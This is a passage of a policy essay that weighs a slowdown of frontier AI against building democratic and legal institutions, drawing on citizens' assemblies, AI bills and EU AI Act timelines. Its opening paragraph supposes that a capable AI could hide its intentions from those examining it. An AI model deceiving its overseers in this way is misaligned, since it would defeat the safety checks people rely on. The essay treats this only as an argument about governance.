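The first prediction concerns when the halt would be lifted. If the law lets companies resume only once they prove their systems safe, they may never resume, because a sufficiently capable AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Restarting would also become more frightening as the halt went on, because chips would keep improving and allow a bigger jump afterwards. And the halt would gain new supporters, such as workers who fear for their jobs, who would want to keep it whatever the engineers found. A government might therefore keep extending a six-month pause without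 anyone ever deciding on a ban. Some past moratoria ended quickly, while others became permanent law.

The second prediction rests on the price of computing, which has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Suppose a government forbids training runs that would now cost $100 million. Only a few companies can afford one, and officials could watch them all. If the price halves every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $6 million after ten years, and better algorithms would lower the price further. To keep the ban effective, officials would have to watch universities and medium-sized firms, and eventually individuals. They might also have to restrict the publication of research, which most democracies treat as free speech.

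IGP makes the international version of this argument. An effective moratorium would need the United States, China, Russia, India and others to let rivals inspect their most advanced hardware and software, and no one could enforce it against a large state that refused. A pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". Anthropic has promised research on how countries could verify a slowdown, but IGP doubts that a lack of such research is the main obstacle. It once tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew well enough what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it.

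IGP also worries about which part of the state would gain power. Two days before Anthropic's June essay, the Trump administration ordered agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the administration had cut the period from 90 days. Still, IGP points out that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption away from civilians. Civilians eventually got it, so the example only partly supports IGP's worry. But the classified test illustrates how governance capacity can grow without public deliberation, because voters cannot discuss a threshold they are not allowed to see.

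The best reply is that these arguments apply much more to long halts than to short ones. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days at a handful of companies requires a few inspectors and a reporting duty, and the price of computing barely changes in that time. Legislators can also make the law expire on a set date unless they vote to renew it. The critics concede some of this. They expect each additional year of a pause to bring less benefit than the one before, while enforcement costs grow, along with the harm to people alive today from delayed medical advances. A short slowdown with a known end might therefore be worthwhile.

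Those who want a ban until the public agrees, or a pause that outlasts a cultural shift, can use much less of this reply. They want the halt to continue by default so that nobody can win by waiting for it to expire. An expiry date protects people against a state that won't give up control, but it also lets development resume even if nobody is ready. A legislature has to choose which of these risks to accept.

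### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that the speed of AI's improvement matters as much as both its builders and its critics suppose. Their essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announces a nonprofit research group and sets out four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology with great potential benefits. The second is that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI improves, which will limit how fast society is transformed. The third is that existing institutions steady society in a turbulent time but need serious reform. The fourth is that defence against AI's risks should be broad and centre on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected part today.

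Kapoor and his colleagues place these views on two axes, how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously that person takes the obstacles between a capability and its effects. People who score high only on the first expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. This group includes many AI executives and, according to the essay, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI because they too think that capability decides everything. People who score high only on the second want technology to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and his colleagues score themselves high on both and think too few people share that position.

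Kapoor and colleagues take medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic but think the sceptic should go on to ask whether regulators can make trials faster without making them less safe, for instance by testing more in computer simulations.

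The same reasoning applies to lawmaking, where it threatens the case for more time. The legislature in the earlier example waits for a striking new model and then needs 24 months to write its rules, so it finishes 14 months too late, with or without a slowdown. If it learns to do the work in 12 months, the rules arrive only two months late. Faster procedure helps even a government that waits for an alarm, and it helps again with the next model.

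Kapoor and his colleagues write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. By their reasoning, a pause would be wasted if it protected existing agencies from having to change.

Their diagnosis is in some tension with their call for "dramatic institutional change". If people and organisations change slowly, parliaments and regulators will too, so reforming them may take the time that a slowdown would provide. Someone who accepts their second thesis could reasonably favour both reform and slower frontier AI development.

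Narayanan and Kapoor developed the same thesis earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative and still "normal". If AI spreads through society only as fast as organisations adopt it, legislators have more time than the charts of task length suggest, whatever the laboratories do. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models and takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

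*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a long response to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and insists that proper governance is urgently needed. A more specific objection is that organisations slow down AI's benefits more than its harms. A hospital must win over its doctors, insurers and regulators before using a new model, while a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers needs nobody's agreement. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident did not wait for any institution to adopt them. Kapoor and his colleagues' answer is resilience, which for the hospital means better defences and working backups, but hospitals also take years to install those.

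## The case for building the institutions first

If parliaments and hospitals need years to prepare, when they start may matter more than how fast AI advances. Supporters of this third position want governments to hire inspectors, draft emergency laws and bring citizens together now, while AI development continues, and they would welcome a later slowdown.

The legislature in the earlier example would have its rules ten months sooner if it started today instead of waiting for a striking new model. Most slowdowns now proposed would gain less time than that.

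Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, took this view on Japanese television. According to the *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang called the growth of AI capabilities good in itself and said the real question was whether society's capacity to check for damage can keep pace. Tang would slow only part of the field, by moving computing power from the least understood systems to uses known to be safe, and wants other work, such as AI translation, to keep accelerating.

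### From a quick consultation to a global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, published a detailed plan for the democratic half of this work in August 2026, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, then a global citizens' assembly with members chosen by lottery to reflect the world's population. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already called for a process of this kind. Landemore now doubts there is time for it, so her plan starts with the fastest stage available and adds slower ones for as long as time allows.

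The plan begins with a consultation through the big chatbots, whose makers would ask users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and no government has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI, a short statement of principles that most people could accept. The draft would show where regions disagree, for instance where Western users stress individual privacy and African and Indian users stress development and national control of data.

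In the next stage, participants would talk to each other online in real time, with AI only facilitating. They would test the draft, replace some of its recommendations and correct the model-generated reasons for the rest.

Finally, countries and regions would hold their own citizens' assemblies, in person and online, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, which Landemore would like the United Nations to convene, would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Only public authorities can supply the official standing, the money and the commitment to act on the results.

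The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which gained influence over decades. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. The comparison also fits poorly with her timetable. She wants a draft within months because AI may advance too quickly to spend years on one, but if the constitution took decades to gain influence, it would come too late to address the dangers that justify the hurry.

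Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, so the draft produced in the opening stage would have limited legitimacy. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the documents. But those corrections took a very long time, and in her plan they come only if time permits. The consultation would also miss people who avoid chatbots because they object to them, and their views matter a good deal to the question.

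She also worries about the models, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society surveyed. If such models summarised everyone's answers, the "global" result might reflect one narrow culture. A single model would also leave no independent record of how it turned millions of answers into one text. Having several models debate each other would leave a better record, but a handful of companies would still control all of them.

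Landemore's appeal to the company heads gives some evidence on whether extra time produces public deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic used input from about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a model, but in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written with a few outside experts. OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input in 2023 and, by Landemore's account, never followed them with anything that reached as far. The companies had almost three years, and Landemore concludes that they lacked the will. If she is right, another year would not by itself have changed much.

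### A witness whom both sides believe

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang addressed the slowdown itself in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They start by asking why the race continued even though Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed that AI should slow down. Companies fear one another, as do Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

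Many people, including Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

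Some invented numbers show the difference. They give the value to one company of each outcome:

| | All rivals slow down | A rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

The company does better to slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will too. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below that threshold. If inspections raise each rival's reliability to 95%, the chance rises to 81%, and the company should slow down without anyone forcing it to. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better to race even if it trusted its rivals completely, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

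So the proposal depends on how companies and governments value a lead. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary advantage that might ruin everyone. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a country facing a rival whose AI was three years ahead could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A general who believes that, and sees little danger of losing control of AI, will want the lead even if the other side is trustworthy.

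Landemore and Tang say that companies and governments that want a shared slowdown need verification and a witness whom every party believes to assure one another. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could supply some of the verification. But when a company hires the evaluators and sets the thresholds they apply, their reports will not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. The proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

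Ordinary citizens can't inspect a model, so the assembly would depend on technical experts, much as a jury does. Its value would be that it has no stake in the race. It is less clear how members from an authoritarian country could be independent of a government they must go home to. The assembly could also report only on what companies and states let someone see, and IGP's proposal for a neutral body on cyberattacks failed for lack of such access.

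### Brakes to hold ready

"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of frontier AI companies signed on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The technical tools might include ways for one country to check that another is not secretly training a more powerful model. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who signed, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

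The statement had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it a day later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count, the signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Thezvi attributes this support to the careful wording, which let people sign whether they thought the danger was immediate or remote.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, objects to that wording. He says readers could take "emerging risks" to mean the faults of today's models, while many signatories mean something that could end civilisation. He also asks how stronger oversight would solve the problem. Thezvi answers that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. That may be right for collecting signatures, but vague wording is a poor basis for public debate because it doesn't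 tell voters what the signatories fear. Even Landemore and Tang, who are sympathetic, misread it. They describe the employees as calling on Washington to back a slowdown, which the employees had carefully avoided doing.

A government that is able to slow AI development may still not do so. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so slowing the industry might cause a crash shortly before an election. This is a reason to settle in advance who decides whether to slow down and on what evidence. The signatories of the statement, whose language Altman said OpenAI helped to shape, leave both questions open.

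### Information first, then binding tests

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why Anthropic did not ask for strict laws sooner. Amodei thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the most important dangers, because nobody knew then exactly what form they would take or how to test for them. Waiting also had a risk, since Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre.

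He draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. When the company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, he says, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

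Anthropic first supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in early 2026. The information was meant to let legislators later aim stricter rules at real risks.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. He now proposes that independent testers examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. The law would limit this power to the four dangers and guard against political favouritism. Any delay in deployment would last as long as the fault did, rather than for a preset number of days.

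Two of his other suggestions fit the same position. He wants drug regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal and clinical tests, so they can adopt the simulations as soon as these work. He also proposes wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, which governments can use to slow job losses and give society time to adapt without slowing AI.

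### Citizens and emergency powers

Citizens' assemblies meet over weeks or months, so they cannot manage an emergency. If a model starts breaking into hospital computers, someone with technical knowledge has to work out within hours what is happening, perhaps using information that would help other attackers. But an assembly can decide beforehand how far officials may go, and another can judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

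An assembly might conclude, for example, that an agency may order a company to shut down a model for up to 30 days, that the agency must publish its reasons within a week, and that only the legislature can extend the order. Officials could then act quickly with public consent already given. People would also know the rules for an emergency before one came, which many did not in the Covid lockdowns.

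An assembly can't foresee every emergency, just as the royal commission on cars didn't foresee the spread of suburbs. But it can limit how long emergency measures last and require that they be public and open to appeal. These rules make sense whatever the danger turns out to be.

### Building before anyone feels the need

Governments seldom spend money on a danger that voters have not noticed. Legislators did pass disclosure laws in 2025, before the alarming incidents of 2026, but those laws required little of the companies. Amodei recalls that it was hard to convince most policymakers to do more, and he attributes their new openness to visible dangers, early economic disruption and a public backlash. He still thinks their first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

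Even preparation seems to require an alarming event first. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. But a less alarming event may be enough to prompt preparation than to prompt a halt, because hiring inspectors costs far less than halting an industry.

Even legislators who are ready to act sometimes ask AI companies for time. New York had already passed one of the first state laws on frontier AI when, in September 2026, members of its State Assembly asked the AI laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They said the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than government now moves.

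Institutions also lose their skills when they are rarely used. Fire brigades stay competent because small fires keep them in practice, but an office with the power to halt AI development might go years without using it. Regular work would help it stay competent. In Taiwan, according to Tang, the digital ministry now holds an assembly on every category of AI risk and brings in people harmed by those kinds of AI systems. The British-based campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to become a regular part of international AI governance. However, the next government would also inherit the tools for monitoring and stopping AI, and it might use them against its critics or against rivals of the companies it favours.

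### Whether a fast consultation is deliberation

Landemore's opening stage would ask hundreds of millions of people what they think, but none of them would hear anyone else's reasons or have to answer an objection. She seems to agree that this isn't deliberation, since she keeps that word for the next stage, where people talk to one another. A chatbot could put opposing arguments to each user, which would be an improvement on an opinion poll, but the user would hear other people's views only as summarised by a company's product.

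Deliberation can still be quick. Tang describes how Taiwan tackled fraudulent online advertisements in 2024 by texting 200,000 random numbers and choosing 447 people to deliberate in groups of ten. AI only facilitated the discussions, and an idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the other nine people. This process fits the definition of deliberation much better than a far larger consultation would, because each participant had to give reasons to people who could reject them.

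Other designs are harder to classify. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation: The Future of AI for Democracy' Workshop Takeaways* describes Habermolt, a system from Singapore in which an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them in online debates. Users can read what their agent said and correct it. The agents do exchange reasons, but the user may never change their mind, or even read the transcript. In a Seoul district, by contrast, fifty randomly selected residents deliberated on climate policy and made the judgments themselves, while AI sorted and summarised comments from other citizens so that the residents heard a wider range of views.

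All these methods need someone to oversee the AI. Weinberg (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. A government that wants a fast consultation would therefore first need to train or hire people who can check whether the model summarised the consultation fairly, which takes time.

A wider objection applies to assemblies of any speed. Some philosophers call an assembly with binding powers an undemocratic shortcut, because a few hundred people deliberate and everyone else must accept the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* urges researchers to focus less on random selection and formal deliberation and more on lasting publics, which shape how large numbers of people act together. Assemblies can inform such a public but can hardly replace it, and nobody has a plan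 for creating one in months.

Landemore's plan is therefore weakest in the situation she designed it for. If AI moves so fast that only the opening stage happens, the result will be a draft that companies collected and their models wrote. The later stages could produce something much better if there is time for them. Institution-builders don't need a slowdown to draft laws and hire staff, but one would help them get large numbers of people to think a question through together.

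### Four questions of fact

The three positions differ partly in values, but four factual questions would settle much of the dispute.

1. What starts law-making? The more often legislators wait for an alarming event, the less a slowdown helps them and the more preparing in advance is worth.

2. Do majorities express a settled will? Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five polls from that year in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, each with different wording. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls can give only broad indications of what the public wants. If these opinions survive argument, politicians already have their instructions and need less time for debate than for legislation.

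3. Does deliberation change decisions? Landemore's plan and the longer pauses both rest on the hope that someone with power will act on what citizens conclude. If officials and companies thank the participants and carry on, neither more time nor a faster method will give the public a say.

4. Does state capacity last? In the United States, as Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, complains, the Trump administration reversed earlier progress on testing, and the government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice. If each new government can undo what the last one built, an early start may gain much less than ten months.

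## How long AI laws take, and what starts them

The European Union's (EU's) AI Act is the best measure of how long a general AI law takes, because the EU has taken such a law further than any other government and officials have dated every step. The European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted the public in 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. It did not wait for anything to go wrong, because it wanted one set of rules for the European market before each member state wrote its own.

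### Five years to most of a law

The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council and the European Parliament were still settling their positions on the EU's AI Act. The Council, where member states' governments vote, had already discussed general-purpose AI. A week after the release, it adopted a text that mostly left the subject for the Commission to deal with later. By June 2023, Parliament wanted binding duties for the makers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect their own young AI companies, and negotiators reached a political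 agreement only in December 2023. The final Act has a full chapter on these models.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but little changed that day because the rules apply in stages. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. Figures in brackets are months since the proposal.

- 2 February 2025 (45): bans on eight practices, social scoring among them.
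- 2 August 2025 (51): duties for makers of general-purpose models, though without fines.
- 2 August 2026 (63): most of the remaining rules, and enforcement.
- 2 December 2027 (79): duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.
- 2 August 2028 (87): duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts.

If we count the time until rules apply in practice, the EU needed 45 months for the simplest part of its AI Act and will need at least 79 for the high-risk rules at its centre. The chapter on general-purpose models went faster. Its duties applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could impose fines 44 months after the release. But legislators were already working on a suitable bill when ChatGPT appeared, and a parliament with nothing drafted would probably have needed longer to produce equally broad rules.

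The EU might also have written a worse law if it had moved faster. If legislators had finished in 18 months, they would have passed the Act in October 2022 with almost nothing about the models that now cause most of the worry, and they would have had to amend it almost immediately. This supports Amodei's fear that a law written early misses the main danger, but the EU's experience also suggests a remedy, which is a bill or law that legislators can add to.

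### Late standards, and a pause for the law

The last two dates on the list replace earlier ones. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to products in August 2027. The EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months, mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

A harmonised standard turns a legal duty, such as keeping an AI system accurate, into steps an engineer can follow, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of these standards in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026, 41 months after the request, they published one standard, on how providers of AI systems should manage quality. The rest are still in development, and the Commission has not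 yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the delay as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to simplify EU digital law. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators justify the delay by saying that standards were late, many member states had not set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. They also ask the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, enough permanent experts.

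Critics objected to the delay for opposite reasons. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's strategy was to "deregulate to accelerate", and that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing the Act. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the package through the Parliament, welcomed the delay, saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release).

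Europe has paused its AI rules, though not the technology, and this is a fairly direct test of whether institutions use the time they get. The early result is poor, since the standards bodies had almost two years, then an extension, and met neither deadline. Their defenders can point out that standards committees work by consensus and often need three years, so the first deadline was probably unrealistic and the bodies will now make good use of the added time. But missing the deadlines had little consequence for the bodies, and the new timetable does not change that.

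The Commission first wanted the rules to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. The Parliament and the governments kept only the final dates, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement of June 2026. People who argue about pausing AI face the same choice between ending it on a date and ending it on a condition. Under the EU's fixed date, the high-risk rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are missing, unless legislators postpone the rules again.

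The amending law took only eight months, from 19 November 2025 to 27 July 2026, and legislators finished it six days before the old rules would have applied. They gave it priority because of that date, when companies would otherwise have faced duties that nobody had explained to them. A deadline can evidently prompt lawmakers to act when somebody powerful wants to avoid the consequences of missing it.

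### A scandal and an open bill

Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's social network X, to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexually explicit images in eleven days, according to *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026). About 20,000 of the images depicted child abuse.

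On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre right to the far left, called for a ban on AI nudity apps under the AI Act (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). The Omnibus, a package meant to make the Act less burdensome, happened to be open to amendment. In March, two committees voted 101 to 9 to add the ban to it, and in June Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than eleven months after the members called for it.

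Britain moved faster because its Parliament had already passed an act that made creating such images a crime. In mid-January the government moved to bring the relevant part of the act into force sooner, according to *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In South Korea, a scandal broke in August 2024 over Telegram groups that shared sexual deepfakes. About a month later, the National Assembly made it a crime even to watch them.

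These are easy cases. Hardly anyone defends nudification apps in public, banning them costs most companies nothing, and voters can already see the harm. A law that lets officials block a frontier model faces rich opponents, and the danger it addresses is mostly still to come. Eleven months is therefore close to the shortest time to expect from the EU, even when a scandal coincides with a suitable bill.

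### Focusing events

John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and found that proposals rarely start as answers to the problem of the day. Specialists develop them for years, often with little prospect of success. Officials' attention moves from one problem to another, and elections and the public mood change what politicians will risk. Occasionally the right problem and political conditions coincide with a developed proposal, which can then suddenly pass even if it had no chance before. Kingdon called this a policy window. A crash or scandal that helps open one is called a focusing event. Windows close quickly, so people whose proposal isn't ready usually have to wait for another.

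Thomas Birkland made the idea testable in *After Disaster* (1997) by defining a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rary, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and reaches the attention of the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did. Seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals to make, while no comparable profession was organised around hurricanes, and after those members of Congress mostly talked about relief.

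The US oil spill law fits this idea well. Congress had argued for some 14 years about a general law on who pays for spills, and kept getting stuck on whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Seventeen months later Congress's Oil Pollution Act became law, and it did not override the state laws. The 14 years of debate left committees with drafts and expertise but did not produce a law.

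This result is mixed for people who want more time for democracy. It suggests that specialists prepare good proposals in quiet years, and that a slowdown could give them more such years. It also suggests that the proposals won't become law until an alarming event occurs. A pause that works makes such events rarer, so it may lengthen the preparation but also delay the law.

Birkland's definition also excludes some of the harms people fear most from AI, because they happen gradually. A society could slowly hand its decisions to machines, or wages could fall by one or two per cent a year, without any sudden event that makes the news. If legislators need focusing events to act, they may never start on such harms, however much time they have.

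Researchers identify focusing events partly by looking back from the laws that followed, which makes events look more powerful than they are. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because many disasters change nothing. An event also has to become public before it can prompt legislation. When a model misbehaves during testing, only the AI company may know, so whether the incident becomes a trigger depends on whether the company has to report it.

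### Congress had the time

Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company heads, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights groups. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that asked for $32 billion a year for research and left lawmaking to the committees. Nearly 39 months after the first forum, about as long as the EU took to put its Act into force, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI.

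A lack of proposals does not explain this. In the week before the first forum, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a plan to license companies that develop advanced models. In September 2026, days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, the same two senators were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presented this push as a result of the panic. The two senators fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs, people who keep promoting a proposal until a policy window opens.

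The House had started a little earlier. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the same things for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only that week, so it can't have started the work. Amodei thinks the flaws that Mythos Preview found in important software that spring did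 more to change minds.

AI bills stalled in the House even while a policy window was open. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately.

The alarms did change what the bills contain. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, could compare three serious ones:

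- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Beyer, the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and his colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Even a bipartisan draft in June had included such an override. The same dispute had delayed the oil-spill law, and there too the states kept their powers after an alarming event.

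The sponsors have little time left. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses and must start again. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by the middle of 2027, which would be quick, most of its measures would start around the end of 2028, more than five years after Schumer's first forum. The White House can move faster. Its task force on advanced AI has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, though a later president could drop the requirement just as quickly.

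A policy window can also lead to a bad law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. He feared that passing it would close a policy window that "feels wide open". Legislators who have passed one AI law can tell voters they have dealt with the matter, and a weak law could ease public alarm as much as a strong one would.

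### Months from start to application

American states and South Korea have passed narrower laws than the EU in much less time. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts what to do instead. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, one of the disclosure laws Anthropic supported, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes.

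South Korea's first AI bills date from 2020 and lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly started again within days, merged 19 bills into one and passed the AI Basic Act that December, three weeks after the president briefly declared martial law. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

The times in the table start from the formal proposal of the measure that succeeded, with two exceptions. The time for Congress starts from the first forum, and the time for the EU's ban on nudification apps starts from the members' appeal.

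| Measure | Start | Rules first apply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification apps | January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | May 2024 | January 2026 | 20 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
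| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
| US Congress, frontier AI | September 2023 | no law | 39 so far |

Counting only the successful attempt makes the faster legislatures look faster than they were. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, and South Korea took more than five years from its first bills. The table also leaves out bills that never passed, which are the majority, so its times are shorter than a citizen should expect to wait.

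With so few cases, the range of times is more informative than the average. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they already do, and a legislature can write such a law in a year. The EU's high-risk rules take longer because they need standards, inspectors and laboratories in 27 countries. Whether law takes too long for AI therefore depends on what the law requires.

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all began work on AI laws without a disaster, though the fame of ChatGPT surely helped in the last three. The record therefore doesn't support the claim that legislators act only after a disaster. It gives better support to the weaker claim that alarm affects how strict a law can be. In calm times, Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one, and the EU passed strict rules but then postponed them. In Washington, a two-man proposal in 2023 included the power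 to block a model, and all three leading bills included it after the incidents of 2026.

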